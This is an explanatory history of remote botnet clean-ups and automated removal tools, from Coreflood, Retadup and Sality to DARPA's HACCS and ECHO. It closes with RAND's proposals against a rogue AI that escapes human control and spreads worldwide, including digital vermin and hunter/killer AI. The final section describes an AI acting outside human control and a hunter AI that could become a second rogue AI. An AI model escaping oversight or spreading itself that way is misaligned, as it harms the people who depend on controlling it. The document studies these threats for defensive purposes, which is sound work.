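TippingPoint left the botnet running. By July 2010 it was back to nearly half its peak size, according to The Register's *Notorious Kraken Botnet Rises From the Ashes* (2010). This regrowth is weak evidence that the company should have acted, because a clean-up in 2008 would not have stopped criminals from infecting new computers two years later.

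*So You Want to Take Over a Botnet* (Dittrich, 2012) describes how a group at the University of Bonn found bugs in Storm, then a large botnet, that let them enter infected computers and stop the program. They demonstrated this in December 2008 and published part of the code, but it worked only on some versions of Windows. One of them, Tillmann Werner, then co-wrote *A Case Study in Ethical Decision Making Regarding Remote Mitigation of Botnets* (Leder, Dittrich and Werner, 2010), which examines how a clean-up would affect owners, police and other researchers, and what emergency might justify one. Werner also worked on the Sality operation of 2026.

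A group of companies and researchers fighting Conficker, a Windows worm, also discussed removing it remotely. They reported that a lack of authority and resources had held them back. In 2012, Dittrich thought that nobody yet had the skill and planning to remove a botnet from every infected machine.

### Bredolab and Coreflood

Police had the authority that researchers lacked, and at first they used it cautiously. On 25 October 2010 the Dutch police took over 143 servers that controlled Bredolab, a program for installing other malware. They estimated that it had infected 30 million computers. Dittrich reports that they used the servers to send victims a simple program, which opened a web page telling them about the infection but did not remove Bredolab.

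The FBI went further with Coreflood, a program that stole banking passwords and had infected more than two million computers. eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* reports that the FBI seized the command servers on 13 April 2011 and replaced them with its own. A federal court in Connecticut had approved the operation. When an infected computer contacted the new servers, they sent a command that stopped Coreflood. The command did not delete the program, so Coreflood ran again each time the computer restarted, and the servers had to send the command again.

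The number of requests from American computers fell from nearly 800,000 a day to under 100,000 in nine days. Much of that fall came from the stop command, since a stopped program sends no requests until the computer restarts, so the fall overstates how many computers were clean. But while Coreflood's operators could not send out new versions, antivirus companies had time to update their products to detect the existing one.

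The FBI removed Coreflood from a computer only if the owner agreed in writing. The consent form warned that the uninstall command had worked in tests but might damage the computer. By June about two dozen organisations had signed, covering some 19,000 computers, around 1% of those Coreflood had infected. Asking for consent addressed Hay's objection, but it worked mainly for organisations that the FBI could identify and that had staff to read the form.

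### One warrant for many districts

Until 1 December 2016, American federal judges could normally issue a search warrant only for property in their own district. A large botnet may have machines in nearly all of the country's 94 federal districts. An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure that took effect that day lets one judge authorise remote access to computers that criminals have damaged, if those computers are in five or more districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to give the owners a copy of the warrant, and may send it electronically.

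Senator Ron Wyden tried to block the amendment because it would let a single judge authorise the government to hack thousands or even millions of crime victims. The Justice Department replied that the amendment changed only which judge investigators could ask for a warrant, and that they would still need to show probable cause. The department's description is correct, but Wyden was right about the practical effect, because few prosecutors would have made 94 applications to clean up one botnet.

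The rule allows agents to search computers and to "seize or copy" information on them, but does not mention repairs. Prosecutors have treated deleting malware as a kind of seizure, which may partly explain why the FBI usually removes the malicious program and leaves the security hole open. Judges have sometimes allowed more than deletion. In early 2024 the FBI cleaned a network of Ubiquiti routers that Russian military intelligence was using, and changed their firewall settings to block remote management. The owners could reverse the change. The MikroTik administrator had made a similar change in 2018 without a warrant.

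### Sending an uninstall command: Retadup

The 2019 operation against Retadup used the method that TippingPoint had rejected, but with official approval. Retadup was a Windows worm that spread largely through infected USB drives and mined cryptocurrency on its victims' computers. Most of the victims were in Latin America, but much of the command system was in France.

Researchers at Avast, a Czech antivirus company, found a flaw in how the Retadup worm communicated. A server could send a reply that made the worm delete itself, without running any new program on the infected computer. Avast took this to the French gendarmerie, which obtained a prosecutor's approval. On 2 July 2019 the gendarmes replaced the worm's command server with one that sent this reply to every infected computer that connected. The FBI dealt with the parts of the system in the United States. By late August the new server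 had cleaned more than 850,000 computers.

The gendarmes had kept the plan quiet because the operators could have sent every computer they controlled ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Botnet operators sometimes fight back. In December 2009, when a group of companies and researchers struggled with the operators of the Mariposa botnet, the operators attacked them with 900 megabits of traffic per second. Dittrich reports that the attack also cut off uninvolved organisations for hours because they shared the same networks.

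Retadup's clean-up avoided Welchia's main faults. It did not scan for victims, install a patch or restart anything, and the gendarmes could stop it by switching off one server. It reached only computers that were still trying to contact that server. Researchers have since written software that automates much of the search for commands like the one used against Retadup.

### Emotet, Qakbot and PlugX

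Police have used the same approach several times since:

| Botnet | How the command reached the machines | Number of machines | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, January–April 2021 | German police sent an update through seized servers | 1.6 million infected in the nine months before | Other malware that Emotet had installed |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | The FBI redirected infected computers to its own servers, which sent an uninstaller | 700,000 identified, including over 200,000 in the US | Other malware that Qakbot had installed |
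| KV-botnet, December 2023 | The FBI used the botnet's own command channel | Hundreds of US routers | The routers' security holes |
| PlugX, July 2024–January 2025 | French police and the FBI sent a self-delete command that was already in the program | About 4,300 in the US | Copies on USB drives |

On 26 and 27 January 2021, police sent computers infected with Emotet an update that made them report only to police servers. The update was set to delete itself on 25 April, which gave companies almost three months to discover that they had been infected and look for anything else the criminals had installed. Immediate removal would have destroyed the clearest sign of the break-in. Police could wait because the update had already cut off Emotet's operators.

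The numbers for Emotet and Qakbot count infected machines, some of which may never have received the uninstaller, for example because they were switched off or had left the botnet. The FBI's figure for PlugX, 4,258 computers, is a better measure of success because it counts deletions.

Removing the program did not stop the criminals permanently, because they kept their skills and customers. Emotet was spreading again by November 2021, partly through computers infected with another botnet, Trickbot. Qakbot also came back, and police had to target it again in May 2025, according to Spamhaus' *Operation Endgame* (2026). But a criminal who loses several hundred thousand machines must spend time and money replacing them, and the owners of the cleaned machines are safer in the meantime.

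Nobody appears to have reported that any of these commands broke a computer. This weakens Endler's objection to the method but does not refute it, because an owner whose machine failed that day would have had little reason to suspect the police. The commands were also easier to test than a patch, because each only removed one known program, while a patch replaces parts of the system that other programs rely on.

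This caution can leave devices vulnerable. The KV-botnet consisted mostly of old Cisco and NetGear routers that their makers no longer supported. Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China, used it to hide its access to American power, water and communications systems. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the FBI removed the malware but not the weaknesses, and that restarting a router could undo the protection. Owners of unsupported routers had to replace them because no patch existed.

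### Entering through a back door: the Exchange servers

Some break-ins involve no botnet to send commands through. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft disclosed four flaws in Exchange Server, software that many organisations use to run their own email. Several hacking groups were already exploiting them to install web shells, small files that let anyone who knows the address and password run commands on the server through a web browser. Many owners patched the flaws and removed the files, but in April hundreds of American servers still had web shells from one of the early groups.

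On 9 April a federal court in Texas authorised the FBI to remove the web shells. On each server, agents opened the shell with the intruders' password, copied it as evidence, and then used it to delete itself. Each shell had its own file name and location, which may have made it harder for owners to find but also let the FBI delete that file without searching the rest of the server.

Cheese had also entered servers through another intruder's back door, but it searched the internet for those servers and spread from each one. The FBI worked from a list of servers and changed one file on each. Its clean-up was also narrower. Agents did not patch the four flaws or look for other malware, so unpatched servers remained open to new intruders, and even a patched server might still contain a second back door.

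The court let the FBI delay telling the owners about the operation. Afterwards, the FBI tried to email them or asked their internet providers to pass the message on. Advance notice might have warned the hackers, but owners who learned of the operation later could not object or examine their servers first.

### Poisoning the contact lists: Sality

Sality, a much harder target, first appeared in 2003 as a virus that infected program files and later became a peer-to-peer botnet. At its peak it had about a million machines, and The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that Europol, the European police agency, has linked it to more than 11 million internet addresses. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) gives 11 million as the number of infected devices, but many devices change address,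 so addresses can outnumber devices, as the counts of Hajime showed. Just over 15,000 machines were still infected in August 2026.

Sality's only function was to download and run other programs. It checked their digital signatures, so infected machines would reject an uninstaller sent by an outsider. But the machines did not check who their contacts were, according to *Peer Pressure* (2026) by CrowdStrike, the security company that carried out the technical work. Each machine kept a list of "super peers", infected machines that anyone could reach from the internet and that passed on the operator's instructions. It checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online and gradually dropped those that failed to answer.

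The operation on 31 August 2026 exploited this in four steps:

1. CrowdStrike's own servers joined the botnet. Sality accepted any reachable machine that gave the right replies.
2. During the regular checks, CrowdStrike manipulated the exchange so that infected machines discarded the genuine super peers. It began with the super peers themselves, because they held the network together.
3. It then filled the empty lists with the addresses of its own servers. These are called sinkholes because they receive the botnet's traffic and pass nothing on.
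4. Most infected machines were behind firewalls, where CrowdStrike could not contact them. It waited until they contacted a sinkhole and then emptied their lists too.

Police in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania also acted against web addresses from which infected machines could have downloaded new programs. The operator could not easily repair the network because Sality spread by attaching itself to program files, and a corrected version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files.

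CrowdStrike had used peer-list poisoning before. In 2014 it had helped isolate GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, and in 2017 Kelihos, a spam botnet. *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet*, published by CrowdStrike, puts Kelihos at 50,000 to 75,000 machines. The FBI used the new Rule 41 in the Kelihos operation, a few months after the rule came into force. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) reports that Werner told Reuters Sality was CrowdStrike's most complex takeover so far. Peer-list poisoning would be harder to use on Hajime, which relies on BitTorrent's public directory.

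All of the machines remained infected. In recent years Sality had mostly installed EggJagger, a program that replaces cryptocurrency addresses the user copies with ones belonging to the operator. CrowdStrike warned that malware already on the machines was still active, so some owners may still be sending money to the operator, who can no longer reach their computers. The operator is still free. Sality can also keep spreading through shared files and USB drives, because that never required instructions.

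The sinkholes give defenders a list of infected addresses. The US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* says that the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that collects data on infected machines, is working with internet providers and national response teams to notify the victims. Removal therefore depends on the owners, as it did with Coreflood.

### Gootloader and infected websites

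Police have also begun to clean websites in bulk. On 12 November 2026 the US Department of Justice announced in *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) that American authorities and their partners had removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers with a court's permission. Criminals had broken into websites that run on WordPress, a common publishing program, and added fake legal documents. Downloading one infected the visitor's computer, and the criminals sold ransomware gangs access to it. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and attacks on at least 44 American victims had cost about $28.8 million.

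Europol gave different figures for the same operation. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, reports that police cleaned 681 websites and took down 14 servers and 218 domains. The counts may well be compatible, because one server can host many websites and Europol probably included work by other countries.

Cleaning a website protects future visitors, so one removal can prevent many infections, but it doesn't help people who have already downloaded the malware. The authorities also advised WordPress users to change their passwords, add a second login step and install patches. Until they do, a criminal who has the old password or exploits a known flaw may be able to put the malware back.

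In an earlier operation, in June 2026, police in four countries cleaned 14,971 WordPress sites infected with SocGholish, another program used to prepare for ransomware attacks. The Shadowserver Foundation (2026) sent out a special report the same day to notify site owners. SecurityWeek cites Shadowserver's count of more than 1.44 million compromised sites that had been available to SocGholish in May, so the police cleaned only about 1% of them. They also took down 106 command servers and domains, which may have protected visitors to many of the uncleaned sites for a time.

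### Notice and foreign machines

A warrant protects the police from prosecution in the country that issued it, but an American judge can't make it lawful to remove software from computers in Brazil or India. In the Qakbot operation, the FBI's servers told infected computers "in the United States and elsewhere" to download the uninstaller, and about half a million of the computers the FBI had identified were abroad. In the Emotet operation, European police sent an update to some 45,000 infected computers in the United States. The Justice Department was careful to say that foreign officers, not FBI agents, had replaced the file.

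Governments have had little reason to complain about operations that help their citizens, and many took part. This goodwill is weaker than legal permission, and governments might withdraw it if a clean-up disabled a hospital or was run by a government that its neighbours distrust.

The PlugX clean-up is the best test so far of asking each country's permission before removing malware. In September 2023 Sekoia, a French security company, paid $7 to take over the internet address of an abandoned PlugX command server. Between 90,000 and 100,000 different internet addresses contacted it every day. Sekoia could have sent all of them PlugX's self-delete command, but it let each government decide. It later reported that 34 countries had asked for data about their infections, 22 had shown interest in removal, and ten had completed the legal arrangements for it. The campaign sent clean-up commands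 to 5,539 addresses.

That is a small fraction of the infected machines, although the American operation was separate. Asking governments therefore meant that far fewer machines were cleaned, and the owners still were not asked. But the slow process let each country consider whether to clean USB drives as well. The simple command left copies of PlugX on these drives, which could infect the computer again. A second method could clean a drive that was plugged in, but it had to change files on the drive, where a mistake could affect the owner's documents.

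Owners may never find out about an operation. In May 2024 Canadian judge Catherine Kane secretly allowed the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) to destroy botnet data on servers, home routers, doorbells and security cameras in Canada. The Federal Court did not release a public version of its reasons until 15 June 2026. The Hacker News reports that it is still unclear whether anyone told the owners. CSIS had also relied on internet addresses that it collected without a warrant. It is unclear whether this collection was lawful, because weeks before CSIS applied to the court, the Supreme Court of Canada had ruled that people can reasonably expect their internet addresses to be private.

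The judge barred CSIS from identifying users or reading their communications, and required it to destroy any personal data it collected by accident. But an owner who doesn't know about the operation cannot check that CSIS followed these conditions, and won't learn that the router needs replacing.

### Laws that give states standing powers

The Canadian case also shows clean-up moving from criminal investigation to national security. The FBI acts under search warrants in criminal cases, whereas CSIS used a power to reduce threats to Canada's security and needed no suspect to prosecute. Without its warrant, erasing data on somebody else's device would probably have been a crime. The judge found that two foreign adversaries controlled the botnets and that the measures were necessary and proportionate. *Canada's spy service received judge's OK to target malware-infected devices* (Bronskill, 2026)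 reports that an official told the court the botnets posed "imminent risks" because their operators could direct them at critical infrastructure.

The Janitor would have needed to show the same imminence to plead necessity, but CSIS had to persuade a judge before acting.

Since 2019, Dutch law has allowed police, with a judge's approval, to enter a suspect's computer remotely and make data on it inaccessible. Japan's active cyber defence law, which parliament passed in May 2025, goes further because it is meant to prevent attacks. It lets specially appointed police officers enter a server that is being used for a serious attack, or soon will be, and delete or disable the malicious software. The Self-Defence Forces may do the same when a sophisticated foreign attack threatens important infrastructure and the prime minister orders it. The law was to take full effect by 2027.

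An independent commission must normally approve each operation in advance, but in an emergency the officers may act first and report afterwards. They may also act against servers abroad without the other country's consent, after consulting the foreign minister. Supporters argue that an attack on a power grid can succeed before another country responds to a request for legal assistance. That is a strong argument for blocking an attack in progress, but a much weaker one for acting against a botnet like Sality, which the police had been working on since 2017.

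Since February 2019, Japan has allowed a national research institute to try common passwords on devices at Japanese internet addresses, under a project called NOTICE. Wifatch and Mirai got into devices the same way. When a password works, the institute changes nothing on the device and tells the internet provider, which contacts the customer. In the first few months, the institute tried about 90 million addresses belonging to 33 providers and logged in to 147 devices. The number may be low partly because it tried only about 100 combinations of usernames and passwords, and many devices did not accept logins from the internet.

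### Asking the customer

Internet providers can also pass on a request for owners to clean up their own devices. Several studies have tested what providers can achieve. In a 2019 randomised trial by Çetin and colleagues, 92% of quarantined customers were clean after 14 days.

An earlier study by much the same group examined 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers at a medium-sized provider between April and October 2017. Quarantined customers saw a page explaining the infection and could visit only a few websites, such as those offering security software. The first two times, they could release themselves by filling in a form, whether or not they had removed the infection. About two-thirds did so. Of the customers who released themselves, 71% had removed the infection during their first quarantine. Of those who needed a second quarantine, 48% removed it during that one. Customers who phoned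 the help desk or waited for the provider to release them had higher clean-up rates.

The earlier study had no comparison group, so some of the 71% might have become clean anyway, as 74% of the customers who were not notified did in the later trial. But most PC malware, unlike Mirai, survives a restart, so quarantine probably accounted for more of the clean-up in the earlier study.

In *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (2021), Rodríguez and colleagues randomly assigned 177 customers of an internet provider with Mirai-type infections to quarantine, email or no immediate notice, and later interviewed 95 of them by phone. The notice listed five steps, including restarting the device and changing its password. Only 24% of the notified customers took all five, but 92% took at least one. Following the instructions made a successful clean-up 32% more likely,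 and competing malware made it 54% less likely. The provider could give only general advice because it could not tell which device in the home was infected.

These methods are slower than an uninstall command. The provider in the earlier study quarantined about 200 customers a month, while the Retadup server cleaned 850,000 computers in two months. But a customer who changes a password or unplugs an old camera removes the weakness that let the malware in, which the police operations seldom did. Quarantine can also deal with malware that has no uninstall command. The customer temporarily loses normal internet access but keeps control over the device.

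Notices work much less well without pressure. Conficker is a useful example because its opponents had blocked its operators' access, leaving only the infected machines to clean. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tracked infections in 62 countries and found that about a million machines still had the worm six years later. Several countries had set up national centres to help providers warn their customers, but infections there did not fall noticeably faster than elsewhere.

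No one controlled Conficker any longer, so owners and providers may have felt little urgency to remove it. The 15,000 machines with Sality are now in a similar position. Whether they are cleaned will probably depend on how many providers are willing to quarantine customers.

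## Automated agents for removing botnets, 2017–2026

Removing Retadup or isolating Sality took specialists months or years, because they had to study each botnet by hand and find a way to reach its machines. Two American projects have tried to automate parts of that work. In 2017 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced HACCS, a programme to develop software agents that would enter infected networks and disable the malware. ECHO, a tool that researchers at Georgia Tech presented in 2025, finds ways to make malware remove itself.

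### HACCS and the neutral networks

DARPA argued in its call for proposals, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017), that better security on military networks would not be enough. Most of a botnet's machines are in neutral networks, whose owners are neither the attacker nor the target. Dealing with each infection separately took too much time and money. DARPA therefore wanted a method that would work even if the owners did not know about the infection and took no part in removing it.

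The vigilantes had wanted the same thing, but in DARPA's briefing for bidders, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)*, Keromytis (2017) called action against individual infected machines "feasible in principle but unreliable and unsafe". He listed Welchia, Hajime and Santy as examples. Santy was a 2004 worm that attacked web forums and prompted a counter-worm.

Keromytis, who managed the programme, planned to give the finished tools to government partners with the legal authority to use them. He put the question of what that authority would be outside the programme's scope. This was a large omission because, as he noted in his slides, most botnet machines are outside US jurisdiction.

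### From finding a network to disabling the malware

The agents were to reach the malware in three steps:

1. Find infected networks from their traffic, and work out which devices and software versions each one contains. This is difficult partly because many devices can share one internet address.
2. Generate an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to get into a device. The software would write exploits automatically from public descriptions of known flaws, some of them only a paragraph of English. An exploit had to leave the device working even if the first step had misidentified it.
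3. Insert an agent through the flaw. The agent moves from device to device inside the network until it can stop the malware, then shuts itself down. It also shuts down if it finds no infection.

The agent could work without entering the infected device. If a worm had taken over a camera and closed the port it came through, for example, an agent could enter the home's router through a known flaw and block the camera's contact with its command server. This would avoid one of Weaver and Ellis's main objections to counter-worms, that attackers usually close the hole behind them.

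The design also avoided Welchia's worst fault, the traffic it generated while searching for victims. Operators would insert a HACCS agent only into networks they had already identified, and the agent's rules would limit how far it could move.

DARPA did not ask for agents that repaired the flaw they used to get in. One bidder asked whether an agent should stay on a device to keep out later infections. Keromytis replied that the rules might allow it, but only for a limited time. Once the agent was gone, the device would be as vulnerable as before.

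### How DARPA planned to verify the agents

DARPA set targets for three phases of 16 months each:

| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of internet addresses characterised | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Accuracy in detecting botnets and identifying devices | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Exploits for known flaws | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Simulated networks in which the agents work | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
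| Share of the agents' code verified | 30% | 75% | 95% |
| Rules of operation | No target | Formally specified | Formally verified |

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification in every case the specification describes, not just the cases somebody tested. The rules of operation would define where an agent could go, when it had to stop, and what it did on critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid, which Keromytis told bidders was within the programme's scope.

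A separate contractor would assemble and evaluate the system, and DARPA barred that contractor from working on the other parts. The last phase was to end with a demonstration in a military exercise. The developers had to measure any unavoidable side effects on a network.

No vigilante is known to have attempted anything like this. The protection a proof offers depends on the accuracy of the information the agent acts on. An agent proven never to enter anything it recognises as medical equipment could still enter a patient monitor if the first step mistook the monitor for a printer. The proof also doesn't cover how the monitor's software would react to the exploit.

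Even a detector with 95% accuracy could flag many clean networks as infected. Suppose that one network in 100 is infected, and that the detector is right about 95% of infected networks and 95% of clean ones. Out of a million networks, it would correctly flag 9,500 and wrongly flag 49,500, so about five out of six break-ins would be into clean networks. The agent would leave when it found no infection, but only after breaking in. DARPA did not define accuracy in its call, so a contractor could have aimed for far fewer false alarms, and operators could have demanded stronger evidence before acting.

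### What HACCS delivered

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $15.2 million for the programme in the 2018 financial year, $19 million for 2019 and a request for $22.5 million for 2020. Plans for those years included testing agents in simulated and contained environments with the agencies that might later use them.

One contractor, Packet Forensics, won awards worth about $21 million to work on identifying infected networks, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Packet Forensics pursues DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security*. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reported a $7.5 million contract for Arizona State University. DARPA was still adding contractors in January 2021, when its *Award Notice for Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)* named the security company Trail of Bits.

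Far less information is available about results. DARPA's acting director, Peter Highnam, said in Munoz's *DARPA sees 'rich space' for advanced AI in cyber operations* that the programme was making strides, but the article gives no figures. DARPA's page now marks HACCS as complete but still describes only its aims.

DARPA does not appear to have published an overall account of whether the agents met their targets. Contractors may have published parts of the work, but the call for proposals warned that some of them would need permission to publish. It is therefore not publicly known how much of the agents' code anyone verified, or whether an agent has ever entered a stranger's network. HACCS is good evidence of what a careful sponsor thought such an agent would need, but not evidence that anyone has built one.

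### ECHO and the malware's own updates

ECHO uses the malware's own download mechanism, so it does not need to break into the infected device. Much Android malware arrives as an app that later downloads its harmful code from the operator's server. This lets the operator change the code and keeps it hidden from automatic checks of the app. These apps generally run whatever the server sends, so an authority that takes over the server, or redirects the traffic meant for it, can send code that removes the app. Avast and the French gendarmerie had cleaned up Retadup in a similar way after analysing it by hand.

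*Hitchhiking Vaccine* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using malware that imitates the Chinese video app Youku. ECHO runs the app in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and records when the app contacts a server, saves or decodes a file, or runs code. It then traces which downloaded data end up running as code, since an app may also download harmless files such as pictures. The fake Youku app downloaded a compressed file, unpacked it, extracted a web page and opened the page in a built-in browser.

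A script in a web page normally can't control the rest of a phone, but the fake app's makers had given their scripts a function that runs system commands. ECHO produces a code template that uses this function to show the user a warning page and start the app's removal. It also identifies which server must send the code and what format the app expects. An investigator adds the warning page's address, tests the code and arranges for the app's requests to reach a server under official control.

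In this example, the removal command opens Android's own uninstall prompt, so the user still has to agree. This is slower than the silent deletions by the FBI and the gendarmes, but it gives owners a choice. Other malware accepts compiled code instead of web pages. An investigator can do more with compiled code because it runs with all the permissions of the malicious app.

### What the 523 successes mean

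ECHO found a usable route in 523 of 702 malware samples, or 74.5%. The code could remove the malware in 470 of them but could only warn the user in the other 53, for instance with instructions for removing the app by hand.

It found no usable route in the remaining 179. Some ran code already inside the app, so there was no download to replace. Others opened only web pages stored on the phone, or gave the pages no function that could warn the user or stop the app. The method worked on 80% of the candidates that load compiled code but only 44% of those that load web pages.

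Georgia Tech's announcement overstated the result when it described ECHO as 75% effective at removing botnets. The researchers started with more than 20,000 Android malware samples, kept those that appeared to run downloaded code, and removed false matches by hand, which left 702. ECHO succeeded on 523 of these, about 75%, but that is less than 3% of the malware they collected, although their quick first check may have missed some suitable samples.

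The successes are also results of analysis that the researchers confirmed by hand, not counts of cleaned phones. Zhang and colleagues developed and tested ECHO only on their laboratory's own devices, including ten Pixel 3 phones, and sent nothing to victims. Nobody yet knows how many infected phones would contact the replacement server, how many users would accept the uninstall prompt, or how often the code would fail on other makes of phone.

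The analysis was fast, taking two to ten minutes in the sandbox and three minutes to an hour for the rest. But the university's statement that removal now takes a few minutes instead of days or weeks should also be read with caution, because an investigator would still need a court order, control of the server and time to test the code. If the app uses an encrypted connection, a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for websites' identities, would also have to issue a new certificate for the replacement server.

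Taking over the servers could be the slowest part of removing a botnet. In one malware family, 109 samples shared just two download routines, so investigators could have reused almost the same removal code for all of them, but the samples contacted 54 different servers. Across the study, 53% of the servers were in the United States and 33% were in China, where an American warrant has no force.

Malware authors could also defeat ECHO fairly easily by signing their updates. None of the samples in the study did this. In 107 of them, the app checked the download against a digital fingerprint, but it also fetched the fingerprint from a server, so investigators who controlled that server could replace it. Wifatch, Sality and later versions of Hajime accepted only code signed by their operators, and ECHO could not have forged those signatures. Zhang and colleagues point out that an operator who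 signs updates and loses the key can no longer update the malware. Hajime's author evidently accepted that risk, and others probably would if police began using ECHO regularly.

HACCS agents could in principle have dealt with signed botnets, because the agents would have entered through flaws in the devices. ECHO is more precise. A phone contacts the replacement server only because it is running the malware, so there is little risk of breaking into clean networks.

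Zhang and colleagues intend ECHO for police and other organisations with legal permission. They cite Rule 41 as the legal basis in the United States, and write that investigators should weigh the side effects and obtain users' consent whenever possible. Their code is public, and it can't check whether the person running it has a warrant. A criminal could buy an abandoned server address, as Sekoia did with PlugX, and use ECHO to help send new malware to the infected phones. The researchers hid the server names in their paper to make this harder.

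### Patches that nobody installs

AI systems can now also find flaws in software and write patches on behalf of its maintainers. In August 2025 DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems searched open-source programs. By DARPA's count, they found 54 flaws planted by the organisers, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for those.

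This kind of automation avoids most of the problems in this history because nobody has to enter a stranger's machine, and the maintainers can test, change or reject a patch before anyone else runs it. If a patch breaks something, they can withdraw it and release a better one.

For the same reason, the patch reaches only machines whose owners or manufacturers install it. The Hacker News' *RondoDox Exploits Unpatched XWiki Servers to Pull More Devices Into Its Botnet* (2025) describes a typical delay. The maintainers of XWiki, a program for running shared websites, fixed a serious flaw in late February 2025. The first known attacks came in March, and in November a botnet was still using the flaw to take over servers. Writing the patch faster would not have helped the owners of those servers, because it was available before the first known attack.

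In 2017, Keromytis told bidders that 99.9% of the flaws attackers exploited had been public for more than a year, citing a 2015 figure from a report by the telecoms company Verizon. The figure is probably too high, because investigators recognise attacks on known flaws more easily than attacks on new ones. Still, it is consistent with Blaster, which kept spreading long after a patch was available.

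Writing patches faster helps when no patch exists, as in the month before Citrix fixed the flaw used to install NOTROBIN. An AI system might also be able to write new firmware for old routers that their makers no longer support, such as those in the KV-botnet. But somebody would still have to install it on each router. An owner who ignored the manufacturer's updates for years is unlikely to look for an unofficial one, and some devices accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

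Automation can make a neglected device less safe. Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, and the second step of HACCS was meant to turn such public information into hundreds of working exploits. Criminals can automate the same step, and so could the makers of an AI-driven worm. Hajime's author needed ten days to turn published flaws into an attack. As that time shrinks, updating late protects owners less, and devices that are never updated are exposed sooner.

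The best remedy on record is an update channel that already has permission to change the device, like the one Deutsche Telekom used to repair its routers. Google can remotely remove malicious apps from many Android phones, and Zhang and colleagues cite this as a precedent for their method. Where such a channel works, there is much less need for ECHO or a HACCS agent. The difficult cases are devices that never had such a channel or whose manufacturer has stopped using it, because even a better patch would not reach them.

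## Proposals to send AI after rogue AI, 2023–2026

Like the vigilantes' worms, HACCS and ECHO targeted software that follows fixed instructions. Since 2023, several writers on AI risk have considered a target that can plan: a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. If a rogue AI copied itself to computers around the world, switching off a single data centre would not stop it, and other AI systems might have to help remove it.

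### RAND's three last resorts

RAND, an American research organisation, published the most detailed proposal in November 2025. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assumes that a rogue AI has spread worldwide, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He considers only measures that might work globally and that the United States could take quickly by itself.

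Two of them do not involve AI. One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. He roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

The other is to shut down the internet, for instance by taking over the 12 organisations that run the central servers for looking up website names. Nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But a capable AI might be able to operate without the names. At best, the shutdown would stop the AI from spreading, and people would then have to remove it without the internet.

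The third option is to release AI tools against the rogue AI. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two, though still highly speculative. He describes two kinds of tool.

### Digital vermin

Digital vermin, the first kind, would copy themselves to the machines a rogue AI uses and keep the processors busy with useless calculations. This would leave the AI less computing power but would not remove it. The idea came from Edward Geist of RAND, who had imagined digital organisms escaping from simulations into real computers.

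Vermeer says the vermin must be able to break into machines and stay there, and to change their own code so that they can infect different kinds of machine and survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would also have a kill switch to stop them all once the crisis was over. He treats the switch as optional, partly because slowing the AI might matter more than the clean-up, and partly because the AI might find the switch and use it.

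The second requirement also makes the third harder to meet. Programs that change their own code and compete for machines are subject to natural selection. If a change happens to disable the kill switch in one copy, that copy survives the stop command and keeps spreading. Even Mozi, a much simpler program, remained active after its shutdown order.

Digital vermin would also overload other people's systems deliberately, as Welchia did by accident. If a rogue AI shares a hospital's server with the appointment system, the vermin's useless calculations would slow both. Vermin that could tell the two apart could probably stop the AI directly. The method makes more sense on machines that only run the AI, such as processors it has rented under a false name, but the company renting them out could simply switch them off.

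### Hunter/killer AI

Hunter/killer AI would spread to the machines that a rogue AI controls and remove the rogue AI from them. Like the rogue AI, it would need to be good at breaking into computers. It would also have to defeat an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power, while remaining under human control or reliably sharing human aims.

Vermeer assumes a hunter could have the first ability, because if a rogue AI has it, people can presumably build another AI that does. He suspects the other two requirements may be incompatible. A hunter that has to wait for permission could lose to an AI that does not, while a hunter with the same freedom as its target might become a second rogue AI. Adding another AI to supervise the hunter might also slow it down.

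The seriousness of this conflict depends on which decisions a person must make. Operators could decide in advance which networks the hunter may enter and let it choose its methods there, much as DARPA planned rules of operation for HACCS. The hunter would then have to wait for a person only when the rogue AI moved to a network not on the list, though it would be waiting much of the time if the AI moved constantly.

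The hunter might have an advantage in computing power. A rogue AI would have to seize it from scattered, defended devices, whereas a government could give the hunter whole data centres. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the limits on the hunter's freedom, provided that ability really depends on computing power. This is consistent with the equations for competing worms, in which doubling a counter-worm's speed greatly reduced infections.

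Running the hunter from a data centre could also make it easier to control. If it reasoned there and sent only commands to the infected machines, its operators could stop it by disconnecting the data centre, much as the gendarmes could switch off the Retadup clean-up.

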